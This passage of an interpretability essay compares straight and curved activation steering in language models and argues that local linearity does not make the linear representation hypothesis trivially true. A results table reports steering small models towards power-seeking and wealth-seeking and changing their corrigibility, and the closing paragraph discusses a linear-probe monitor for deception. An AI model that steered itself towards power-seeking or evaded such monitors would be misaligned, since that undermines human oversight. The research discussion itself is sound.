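and the score is the sum over the 50 steps. The sum inside the logarithm is an overlap that equals 1 for identical outputs. If we spread the weekday scores evenly over the steps, the overlap is about 98% on the straight line and 99% on the curve. For ages, it is 76% and 90%. An average weekday output on the straight path was thus nearly natural, although the middle of the path may have been much worse. On ages, even steering along the curve gave outputs some way from the natural ones.

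In the third test, Wurgaft and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, varied 32 of the 64 components and did not use the activation curve, yet its result bent towards that curve. It could have stayed on the line or moved elsewhere, so this is good evidence that natural intermediate outputs favour a curved path. Those outputs aren't enough to determine the path, however, since for every task except weekdays the researchers added a penalty to stop the search from reaching its targets through activations of unusual length.

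The approach also works on surfaces. In one task, the prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words over a 5 × 5 grid, with an arbitrary noun such as "film" or "rain" at each point. Llama's activations for the 25 words formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted sheet changed the row but barely changed the column, and moving along the other did the reverse. In Llama 3.1 70B, weekday questions with additions of up to 20 days produced a stack of circles, one for each range of additions. The model was less certain on the circles for larger additions, but moving round a circle still took its answers through the days in order.

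### Three measures of length

Wurgaft and colleagues describe each kind of steering as a geodesic under a different measure of distance. A matrix $G(h)$, called a *Riemannian metric*, sets the cost of a small movement at each activation $h$, and the length of a path $\pi$ is

$$L(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^\top G(\pi(t))\,\dot\pi(t)}\;dt,$$

where $\dot\pi$ is the path's velocity.

The *flat metric* is the identity matrix. Every movement costs its ordinary length, so the shortest path is a straight line.

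The *density metric* makes movement expensive where ordinary activations are rare. If $\rho(h)$ is the density of activations and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants,

$$G(h) = \frac{1}{a\,\rho(h) + b}\,I,$$

and one unit of movement costs $1/\sqrt{a\rho + b}$. Take the weekday circle of radius 1, with a density of 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, and let $a$ be 1. With $b = 0.1$, going from Monday to Thursday costs 2.57 along the circle and 6.17 along the chord. With $b = 2$, the costs are 1.55 and 1.38, so the chord is shorter. The path follows the circle only if a unit of movement off it costs more than 1.38 times as much as a unit along it, and 1.38 is the geodesic ratio for these two days. In the experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues didn't have to choose $b$, because they moved directly along the spline.

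The *pullback metric* measures a movement by its effect on the output. With $J$ as the Jacobian of the output with respect to the activation, and $g$ as a metric on outputs,

$$G(h) = J^\top g\,J + \epsilon I.$$

If the output depends only on the activation's first entry, the penalty for changing the second entry is almost zero, but the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it positive.

The result depends on $g$. If the outputs may take any values, the shortest path from 100% probability on Monday to 100% on Thursday passes through a 50–50 mixture of the two and never makes Tuesday likely. Straight steering produces the same sort of jump. For the path to pass through the days in order, the outputs must be constrained to the output curve.

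An experiment on a small video model that predicts the next frame of a game, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, shows the difference. When Wurgaft and colleagues optimized activations for the shortest unrestricted path in output space, the activations left the activation curve. As they raised the penalty for leaving the output curve, the activations moved back onto the activation curve. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill. These frames are better evidence than the 0.996 correlation between the activation and output curves, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from each activation's distance to the average activation for each position, which built in much of the match.

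### What the comparison leaves open

All the language tasks have a known set of answers, and each answer appears directly in the output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not test refusal or sycophancy. They also measure only the next token. By layer 28, the model has already computed the answer and has few layers left, so one would expect the activations to resemble the outputs. The experiments therefore show that moving activations along a curve can change the answer, but they don't show that the model uses the curve to compute it.

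The naturalness score uses a curve fitted to the same model's outputs, but it doesn't use the activation curve, so a path along the activation curve could have scored badly. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by the same researchers, makes the similar point that the two geometries need not have matched. Circularity is a stronger objection to using the score to rank steering methods, because someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" doesn't need it to pass through "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

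The straight baseline is a bigger problem because it differs from the curved method in more than the shape of the path. The researchers replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but on the curve they replaced only the part in the 64 components and kept the rest from the prompt. Some of the strange outputs on the straight path may come from losing the rest of the prompt's activation rather than from the path's shape.

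Both methods also differ from ordinary steering, which adds a vector and so preserves whatever distinguishes one prompt from another. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses a version closer to ordinary steering. For a prompt with activation $a$ that mentions the day $s$, the steered activation is

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the average activation for that day and $\sigma(u)$ is the target point on the spline. When the target is another weekday, the added vector is an ordinary difference of means, and in between it follows the curve. To use this method, one has to know the starting day.

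### Learning the curve without labels

Fitting the spline requires knowing the right answer for each prompt and deciding whether the curve is a loop or has two ends. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) remove both requirements in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They train a small network to turn activations into short codes, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs. In the pullback metric, this network's Jacobian replaces the model's, which takes a lot of compute to calculate. To steer, they start with a straight path of 50 points and adjust the points to shorten the path under the learned metric. They still have to list the possible answers, such as the seven weekdays.

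They tested the method on the same four tasks, with the straight line and the labelled spline both confined to 64 components. The table shows each method's departure from natural outputs. (These scores aren't comparable with those above.)

| Task | Line | Labelled spline | Label-free path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 |
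| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 |

When both baselines use the same 64 components, the spline has almost no advantage over the line. This isn't a serious challenge to Wurgaft and colleagues, because the baselines didn't steer the model properly. At the end of the weekday paths, the target day had a probability of only 0.05, and a weekday was the most likely token at just 4 or 5% of the points along the way. Wurgaft and colleagues got smooth transitions by replacing the same number of components, and neither paper explains the difference.

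Oozeer and colleagues point out that the label-free method replaces the whole activation. At the end of the age paths, the target's probability was 0.79 with this method and 0.14 with the baselines. The route can't explain this gap. The endpoints are fixed in advance, so any path to the same endpoint, including a straight one, would also have given 0.79 if it had replaced the whole activation.

It is harder to say whether the learned route is better than a straight one. For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also computed the exact pullback metric, and the resulting paths differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. However, both searches started from the same line, so the paths would also be similar if neither search had moved far from it. But every point on the learned weekday paths made a weekday the most likely token, which was not true of the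 straight paths of Wurgaft and colleagues. Testing a straight path that replaces the whole activation would settle the question, and Oozeer and colleagues list this control as future work.

When the concept was age, the learned path seems to have shifted probability directly from one answer to the other. It passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the spline. The Hellinger length of its outputs was 1.10, close to the 1.11 of a direct shift between two outputs with no overlap. A pullback metric that allows any output would favour such a path. A path through dozens of ages, each with its own distribution, should be long, although Oozeer and colleagues regard the spline's length of 8.1 as overshooting.

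### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* applies a curved method to behaviours without ordered answers, such as power-seeking, and steers while the model generates text. It fits a curved surface with *polynomial kernel PCA*, which runs a principal component analysis on products of an activation's entries as well as on the entries themselves. For two-number activations $x$ and $y$, for instance,

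$$(x \cdot y + 1)^2 = x_1^2y_1^2 + x_2^2y_2^2 + 2x_1x_2y_1y_2 + 2x_1y_1 + 2x_2y_2 + 1.$$

This is the inner product of two longer vectors that contain squares and products, so computing it doesn't require writing those vectors out. A straight step in the space of these features can correspond to a curved path in activation space.

The method takes the difference of the two class means in the new coordinates and scales it to a unit vector $\hat z$. If $\phi$ converts an activation to these coordinates and $\psi$ approximately converts it back, the steered activation is

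$$h' = h + \psi\big(\phi(h) + \alpha\hat z\big) - \psi\big(\phi(h)\big).$$

This is still addition, but the added vector depends on the activation. For a small $\alpha$, this vector is tangent to the fitted surface at the point that corresponds to $h$. Converting features back to an activation can only be approximate, because many feature combinations match no activation. For example, if the features are a number and its square, the midpoint between the features of 0 and 2 is (1, 2), which matches no number because the square of 1 is 1.

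The synthetic tests mentioned earlier put two classes on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions, whose radius was 10 divided by the curvature. Straight and curved steering performed similarly below a curvature of 2. Straight steering began to break down at a curvature of 8, where the radius was 1.25 and steering strengths went up to 20. If the mapping into 512 dimensions preserved lengths, the strongest push was 16 times the radius, much too far to expect straight steering to work.

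The language-model results are mixed. The upper half of the table gives the percentage-point rise in the probability of choosing the behaviour, and the lower half gives the rise in a trait score out of 100.

| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B: Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
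| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering did better than straight steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in five. The largest gain was for corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in Phi-3.5-mini, where straight steering had almost no effect on any of the four behaviours. The straight pushes may have been too small. The straight vector has length 1 before scaling, while one unit in the kernel coordinates can move an activation by a different distance. A fairer test would move the activations the same distance with both methods.

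How far the curved method moves different activations may indicate when it helps. Every push has the same length in the kernel coordinates, but the distance the activation moves varies. For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, activations further from their counterparts in the other class tended to move further, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54, and Curveball steering beat the straight vector on all three in Llama. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility and between 0 and 0.14 for the four traits, and straight steering won four of those five comparisons in Llama. The correlation is a useful check to try, but it is not yet a reliable rule because the pattern was noticed after the fact and covers only eight concepts.

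The curved method also requires more data and computation. The researchers generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for their datasets, whereas the original behaviour datasets have 200 to 300 examples each. The model also has to convert each new token's activation to kernel coordinates and back.

### When a straight line is enough

Goodfire acknowledges that steering along a straight line works when the concept lies on a straight line. It can also work when the concept lies on a curve, depending on which two values the steering moves between and whether anything between them matters.

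For a concept with two values, the chord between the class means ends at the desired mean, whatever shape the activations have in between. The activation halfway along may be unlike any ordinary one, but a user who wants the second value has no reason to stop there. How cleanly the two classes separate matters more. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of this separation correlate with the success of steering vectors across model families, even after accounting for major confounders. A fixed vector can still fail if the context changes the direction, but fitting a curve along the concept wouldn't fix that.

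If the values in between do matter, the length of the move decides. A chord across an arc of length $s$ and curvature $k$ is furthest from the arc at its middle, by

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \cos\frac{ks}{2}\right) \approx \frac{k s^2}{8}.$$

This is a quarter of the error at the end of a tangent step of the same length, because the chord returns to the curve. On the weekday circle of radius 1, the figures are:

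| Move | Geodesic ratio | Largest distance from the circle | As a share of the arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.03 | 0.10 | 11% |
| 2 days | 1.15 | 0.38 | 21% |
| 3 days | 1.38 | 0.78 | 29% |

For a one-day move, a fitted curve would improve little on a straight line, and even less if ordinary Tuesday activations varied by more than 0.10. A low geodesic ratio suggests that the curve would also add little for longer moves, unless sparse or noisy data distort the estimate.

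A long move can also consist of several short chords. Going from Monday to Thursday through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday keeps the activation within 0.10 of the circle, while the direct chord strays as far as 0.78 from it. This method uses the same labelled averages as the spline but doesn't require choosing how the curve bends between them. The weekday prompts provide no averages there to check that choice.

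## Does local linearity make the linear representation hypothesis trivially true?

Short enough straight steps can follow any smooth curve, as the chords from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday do. One could therefore object that no measurement can count against the linear representation hypothesis, because if every smooth curve is nearly straight up close, even a network that kept all its concepts on curves would have a direction for each concept at every activation.

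### The argument in four steps

1. Networks compute functions that are differentiable almost everywhere.
2. A differentiable function is close to linear near each point.
3. So every concept that a network encodes smoothly has a direction at each activation.
4. So the linear representation hypothesis holds, whatever the network has learned.

The first two steps hold for a network with random weights just as they do for a trained one. If the argument worked, the hypothesis would be true of the random network too, and we could learn nothing about a model's training from finding concept directions in it. The first three steps are roughly right once qualified, but the fourth doesn't follow from them.

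### Kinks, jumps and missing directions

ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no single slope. A random activation almost never lands exactly on a kink, which is all that "almost everywhere" means, but it may land very close to one. If a ReLU's input is −0.01, its slope is 0, so by the tangent approximation, adding 1 to the input should leave the output unchanged. In fact, the output rises by 0.99. Many current models use smooth variants of ReLU, which have a slope everywhere, but that slope can still change over a short distance.

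The slope can also exist and be zero, which leaves no direction to follow. In the cat-and-happy model, the later part that multiplies the two entries has the Jacobian (0, 0) at the neutral text without a cat. More generally, a model's most likely next word stays the same under small pushes and then switches. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a local approximation predicts that steering never changes the word.

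Step 3 also moves from the network's function to its concepts, which need not vary smoothly. For example, a text is either in French or not, so this concept has no derivative to take. Subtracting one class mean from the other gives a direction, but so does subtracting any two distinct points, so the direction's existence isn't evidence that the concept is represented linearly.

A property can also have a tangent even if the network doesn't use it. If the average activation shifts slightly with the number of commas in a prompt, comma count has a tangent direction even if no later layer responds to it. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the *formation* of a representation (a linear probe can decode the property) from its *use* (later computation depends on it). Barez and colleagues add that some features may emerge from the workings of circuits rather than exist as explicitly represented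 objects. Average activations could still trace a smooth curve as such a feature varied, and step 3 would assign it a direction.

### How near is near enough?

Suppose a network computes sin(1000*h*) from a single number *h*. This function is differentiable everywhere, and at *h* = 0 its slope is 1,000.

| Push from *h* = 0 | Tangent's prediction | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0998 |
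| 0.001 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | 100 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.83 |

At a tolerance of 10%, the linear range is about 0.0008. Two activations of length 100 that differ in direction by one degree are 1.7 units apart, about 2,000 times that range. Step 2 is true of this function, but it's useless for predicting how the output differs between two ordinary inputs. Differentiability guarantees some linear range at each point for any tolerance above zero, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum size for that range.

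A straight line fitted to the whole function does no better. If *h* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the function's average slope is practically zero, and by the Stein identity the slope of the best-fitting line equals that average.

A claim about local structure also requires other activations nearby, and in high dimensions there may be none. Suppose activations vary independently in 100 dimensions, each with the same normal distribution. The chance that two of them lie within half the typical distance of each other is less than one in ten trillion, so even a sample of 100 million would almost certainly contain no such neighbour for a given activation. In one dimension, neighbouring activations in a sample of that size would typically be much closer together than a thousandth of the sample's spread.

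The forum post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* discusses a local version of the hypothesis. The post assumes that a network's workings split locally into features in separate low-dimensional subspaces, and that the data within each subspace is smooth, by which it means approximately linear from close up. Without the low-dimensional subspaces, according to the post, random data points would be so far apart that locality would be meaningless. The local version therefore assumes that each feature occupies only a few dimensions, which doesn't follow from calculus.

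Trained networks are probably much smoother than sin(1000*h*), but we can only find out how much smoother by measuring. In the derivative test described earlier, the response had usually stopped being linear by the time the steering coefficient reached 1.

### A direction at every point, or one direction for all

Step 4 fails even for a perfectly smooth network with long linear ranges, because it swaps the order of two quantifiers. Write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", and let $F(h)$ be a concept's value as the later layers compute it. Steps 1 to 3 support at most

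$$\forall h\;\exists v:\quad F(h+\alpha v)\approx F(h)+\alpha \quad\text{for small } \alpha,$$

whereas the linear representation hypothesis needs

$$\exists v\;\forall h:\quad F(h+\alpha v)\approx F(h)+\alpha \quad\text{for every useful } \alpha.$$

Local linearity gives a concept a direction at each point, but it doesn't guarantee that the same direction works at every point. On the weekday circle, each day has its own tangent towards the next day, and we saw that Monday's tangent moves four of the seven days backwards.

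Proponents state the hypothesis in the second form. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, by Park, Choe and Veitch, defines it through counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen". Any single pair has a difference vector, so testing the hypothesis requires checking whether the difference vectors of several pairs point in similar directions. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because in thousands of dimensions two unrelated difference vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. In the experiments on LLaMA-2 7B described at the start, the relation between a thing and its part failed this test.

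The same contrast appears within individual models. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for a linear map from a subject's activation to its object's. They tended to find one for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for relations whose members occur together less often, such as a company and its chief executive. The network is equally differentiable in both cases, so local linearity can't explain the difference.

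A related proof shows that the linear representation hypothesis gets much of its content from requiring a single linear map. To support a claim that a network implements some algorithm, researchers often use an *alignment map*, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They test the map by taking a variable's value from one input, inserting it into the run on another, and checking whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm. The proof needs only fairly weak conditions, such as different inputs always producing different activations.

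Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on the swapping test in language models with random weights, and aligned the algorithm with small trained models that couldn't do the task at all. They note that the problem doesn't arise if the map must be linear.

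Allowing a separate direction at each activation loosens that restriction in a similar way. Directions that may turn freely from one activation to the next can follow any smooth curve, so together they amount to a nonlinear map. The important question is therefore how freely they may turn. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a map's complexity can be informative even when its existence isn't.

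*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* measures a claim's strength by the largest set of coordinate changes under which it still holds. A straight line stays straight under any affine change (an invertible matrix plus a constant shift), but a smooth nonlinear change can bend it. A curve with a tangent still has one after either kind of change. On this measure alone, the local claim would be stronger than the claim of straightness, even though every smooth curve satisfies it. A measure of strength must also account for what result would make the claim false.

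### What the global claim adds

In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah tries to define that claim. He thinks the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, conflated two ideas: that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He considers the second much deeper and splits it into two properties. In *composition as addition*, the activation for several features is the sum of their separate vectors. In *intensity as scaling*, a feature's vector is multiplied by a larger number when the feature is more strongly present.

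A circle can satisfy both. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle centred on zero, and the activation for a happy text about Tuesday is Tuesday's vector plus the vector for "happy". Each day then has its own ray from the centre through its point on the circle, and moving outwards along it represents that day more strongly. Olah describes such a feature as something like a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. Tuesday's ray is perpendicular to the circle's tangent at Tuesday. Moving along the ray strengthens "Tuesday" in any text, while moving along the tangent shifts the day towards Wednesday and works only near Tuesday.

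A curve can represent a temperature and its intensity separately, which a single line through zero can't. If a model stored temperature along such a line, 10 degrees at double intensity would have the same activation as 20 degrees. The two activations differ on a curve where each temperature has its own ray.

We can compare these claims using the encoding map $\varphi(v; c)$, again treating the context $c$ as a single number. Local linearity needs only the first derivatives of $\varphi$ to exist. The global claims require second derivatives to be zero:

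$$\frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial v\,\partial c}=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial^2\varphi}{\partial v^2}=0.$$

If the mixed derivative on the left is zero everywhere, the concept and the context contribute separate terms, which is composition as addition. If the derivative on the right is also zero, the concept's contribution lies on a straight line, and one steering vector works from every starting value in every context. A curved concept can therefore satisfy Olah's two properties while violating the usual one-direction form of the hypothesis. A smooth network can violate both forms. For example, if happiness $v$ and cats $c$ produced the activation $(v, c, vc)$, one more unit of happiness would add $(1, 0, c)$, which depends on how much the text is about cats.

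Olah treats his two properties as claims that could be false. He writes that if representations are not linear in this sense, it is "back to the drawing board", because questions such as how to interpret a network's weights would reopen. He would have no reason to consider this possibility if differentiability guaranteed the hypothesis.

### When one vector works everywhere

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) learn steering vectors without labels, from the differences between the activations of paired texts. In an appendix, they argue that if a change in a concept always adds the same vector, the encoding must be affine.

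The proof is short for a single concept with the value $t$. Suppose that raising it by $s$ adds a vector $d(s)$ that doesn't depend on the starting value:

$$\varphi(t+s) = \varphi(t) + d(s).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ gives $\varphi'(t+s) = \varphi'(t)$. If this holds for every $s$, the tangent is the same vector $w$ everywhere, and so

$$\varphi(t) = \varphi(0) + t\,w,$$

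which is a straight line. In the other direction, a straight line gives $d(s) = s\,w$, the same from every starting point.

The appendix's derivation omits the essential condition "for every $s$". Its argument that all second derivatives vanish compares the Jacobians at only two points, separated by one shift. The helix $(t, \cos t, \sin t)$ is a counterexample. Increasing $t$ by $2\pi$ always adds $(2\pi, 0, 0)$, and different values of $t$ give different activations, yet the curve bends everywhere. The paper's main results assume that shift sizes vary continuously, and the conclusion does hold if, for every such size, the added vector doesn't depend on the starting value.

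Experiments should therefore test a steering vector at several sizes as well as on several inputs, because a curved encoding must have some step size at which the required vector depends on where the step starts. If no two tangents differ by a vector longer than $\eta$, the vectors for a shift of size $s$ differ by at most $\eta s$ between any two starting points. A slightly curved encoding can therefore come close to having a single steering vector, so it is possible to make claims that are stronger than the trivial local one but weaker than the exact global one.

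### Versions that a measurement could refute

If defenders of local linearity don't state the distance over which it holds, they can explain away any failed intervention by saying that the push was too large. Defenders of the weak hypothesis can excuse failures in a similar way. Three versions avoid this problem.

**The linear range is at least as long as the spread of activations.** Here the spread is the standard deviation of the activations' positions along the concept's curve, and the tolerance is 10%. If the activations are evenly distributed over an arc of a circle, this version holds when the arc spans less than about 40 degrees. Doubling the length of every activation doubles both the range and the spread, so it doesn't change whether this version holds. This version would be refuted if a step of one standard deviation gave an error above 10% from most base points. If we take the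 typical geodesic ratios between personas at face value, they correspond to arcs of more than 100 degrees, which is far too long for this version to hold.

**The tangent stays the same across contexts.** Testing this claim requires choosing the contexts, such as languages or kinds of text, and the lowest acceptable cosine in advance. A cosine below this threshold after correction for noise would refute the claim. The cosine of about 0.41 between the English and Swahili assistant axes would refute it for any higher threshold. Because a cosine depends on the choice of coordinates, a safer test is to steer in one context with a vector from another. If the vector has no effect there, or the opposite effect, the claim is false for that pair of contexts.

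Lee and colleagues propose the condition that one linear readout leaves only a small error, within a specified tolerance on a specified dataset. This is similar to the robot paper's linear readability. The condition would be refuted if even the best linear readout had an error above the tolerance on new texts from the same source.

The readout version becomes trivial again if researchers may choose the dataset after the test. In a small enough neighbourhood, a linear readout works for nearly any concept that depends smoothly on the activation, as in step 2. Small neighbourhoods also contain few texts, so even a perfect fit may be weak evidence. Researchers should therefore fix both the dataset and the tolerance before the test, and express the tolerance as a share of the concept's variance.

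Four invented concepts from earlier sections show that these versions can conflict. The weekday circle and the helix are assumed to be the same in every context, and the helix covers one full turn.

| Concept | Linear range as a share of the spread | Same tangent across contexts | Variance explained by the best linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No limit | Yes | 100% |
| Helix | 0.16 | Yes | 100% |
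| Weekday circle | 0.11 | Yes | 66% |
| News reports and poems | No limit within either | No | 100% |

For the weekday circle, the readout predicts the day's number in the week and does badly because Sunday is next to Monday. In the last row, the first entry of the activation represents the concept in news reports, and the second represents it in poems. The readout direction (1, 1) recovers the concept in both, but a steering vector from one context doesn't match the concept's direction in the other. So a probe can have no error even when the linear range is short or the concept's direction changes completely between contexts.

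Conversely, a concept can add the same vector to every text and still be hard to read because other concepts interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* finds that linear accessibility is a meaningfully stronger assumption than linear representation. Olah considered adding a third property to the definition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. Neighbouring points on a curved feature are nearly parallel, so a model may have trouble telling them apart. He left the property out because he wasn't sure how to formalize it or whether it belonged.

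### Is the local version enough?

Local linearity is enough for some purposes. Predicting how a small push will affect one prompt requires only the Jacobian at that prompt, whether or not the same direction works elsewhere. Steering by small amounts on inputs like those used to find the vector requires a long enough linear range and a stable tangent, but only over those inputs. Even a direction that changes from one activation to the next can be useful, because one backward pass gives the readout direction for each new activation. The forum post on linear regression predicts that a collection of linear models, fitted at different levels of detail, will describe a network better than a single one. If it's right, local linear models would be a reasonable way to study a network.

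This defence still depends on measurement. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* criticizes the argument that steering is justified because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A steering vector changes the input to every later layer, and these layers respond nonlinearly, so the additions don't make the final effect predictable. A network without residual connections is also a linear combination of its layers' outputs in the same sense, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. The note concludes that the success of additive steering is an empirical finding and that the methods should be judged by their results. Differentiability is also a fact about the architecture, and it gives no more assurance that a steering vector of a particular size will work.

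Critics can reply that this defence concedes the global hypothesis, and I think they are right. Much of the hypothesis's appeal came from being able to reuse the same direction across texts. We can list a model's concepts with one vector for each only if the vectors keep their meaning from one text to the next. The argument from architecture also requires fixed directions, because if a feature's direction changes with context, we can't tell how a neuron responds to the feature from the neuron's weights alone.

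The local hypothesis can still be useful if we give up the global one. For example, if a monitor uses one readout direction to detect deception, then on texts like those used to train it, it may be enough to know that linearity holds locally and over what measured range. But on an unfamiliar text, the monitor relies on the direction having the same meaning there, which a derivative at the training texts can't establish.
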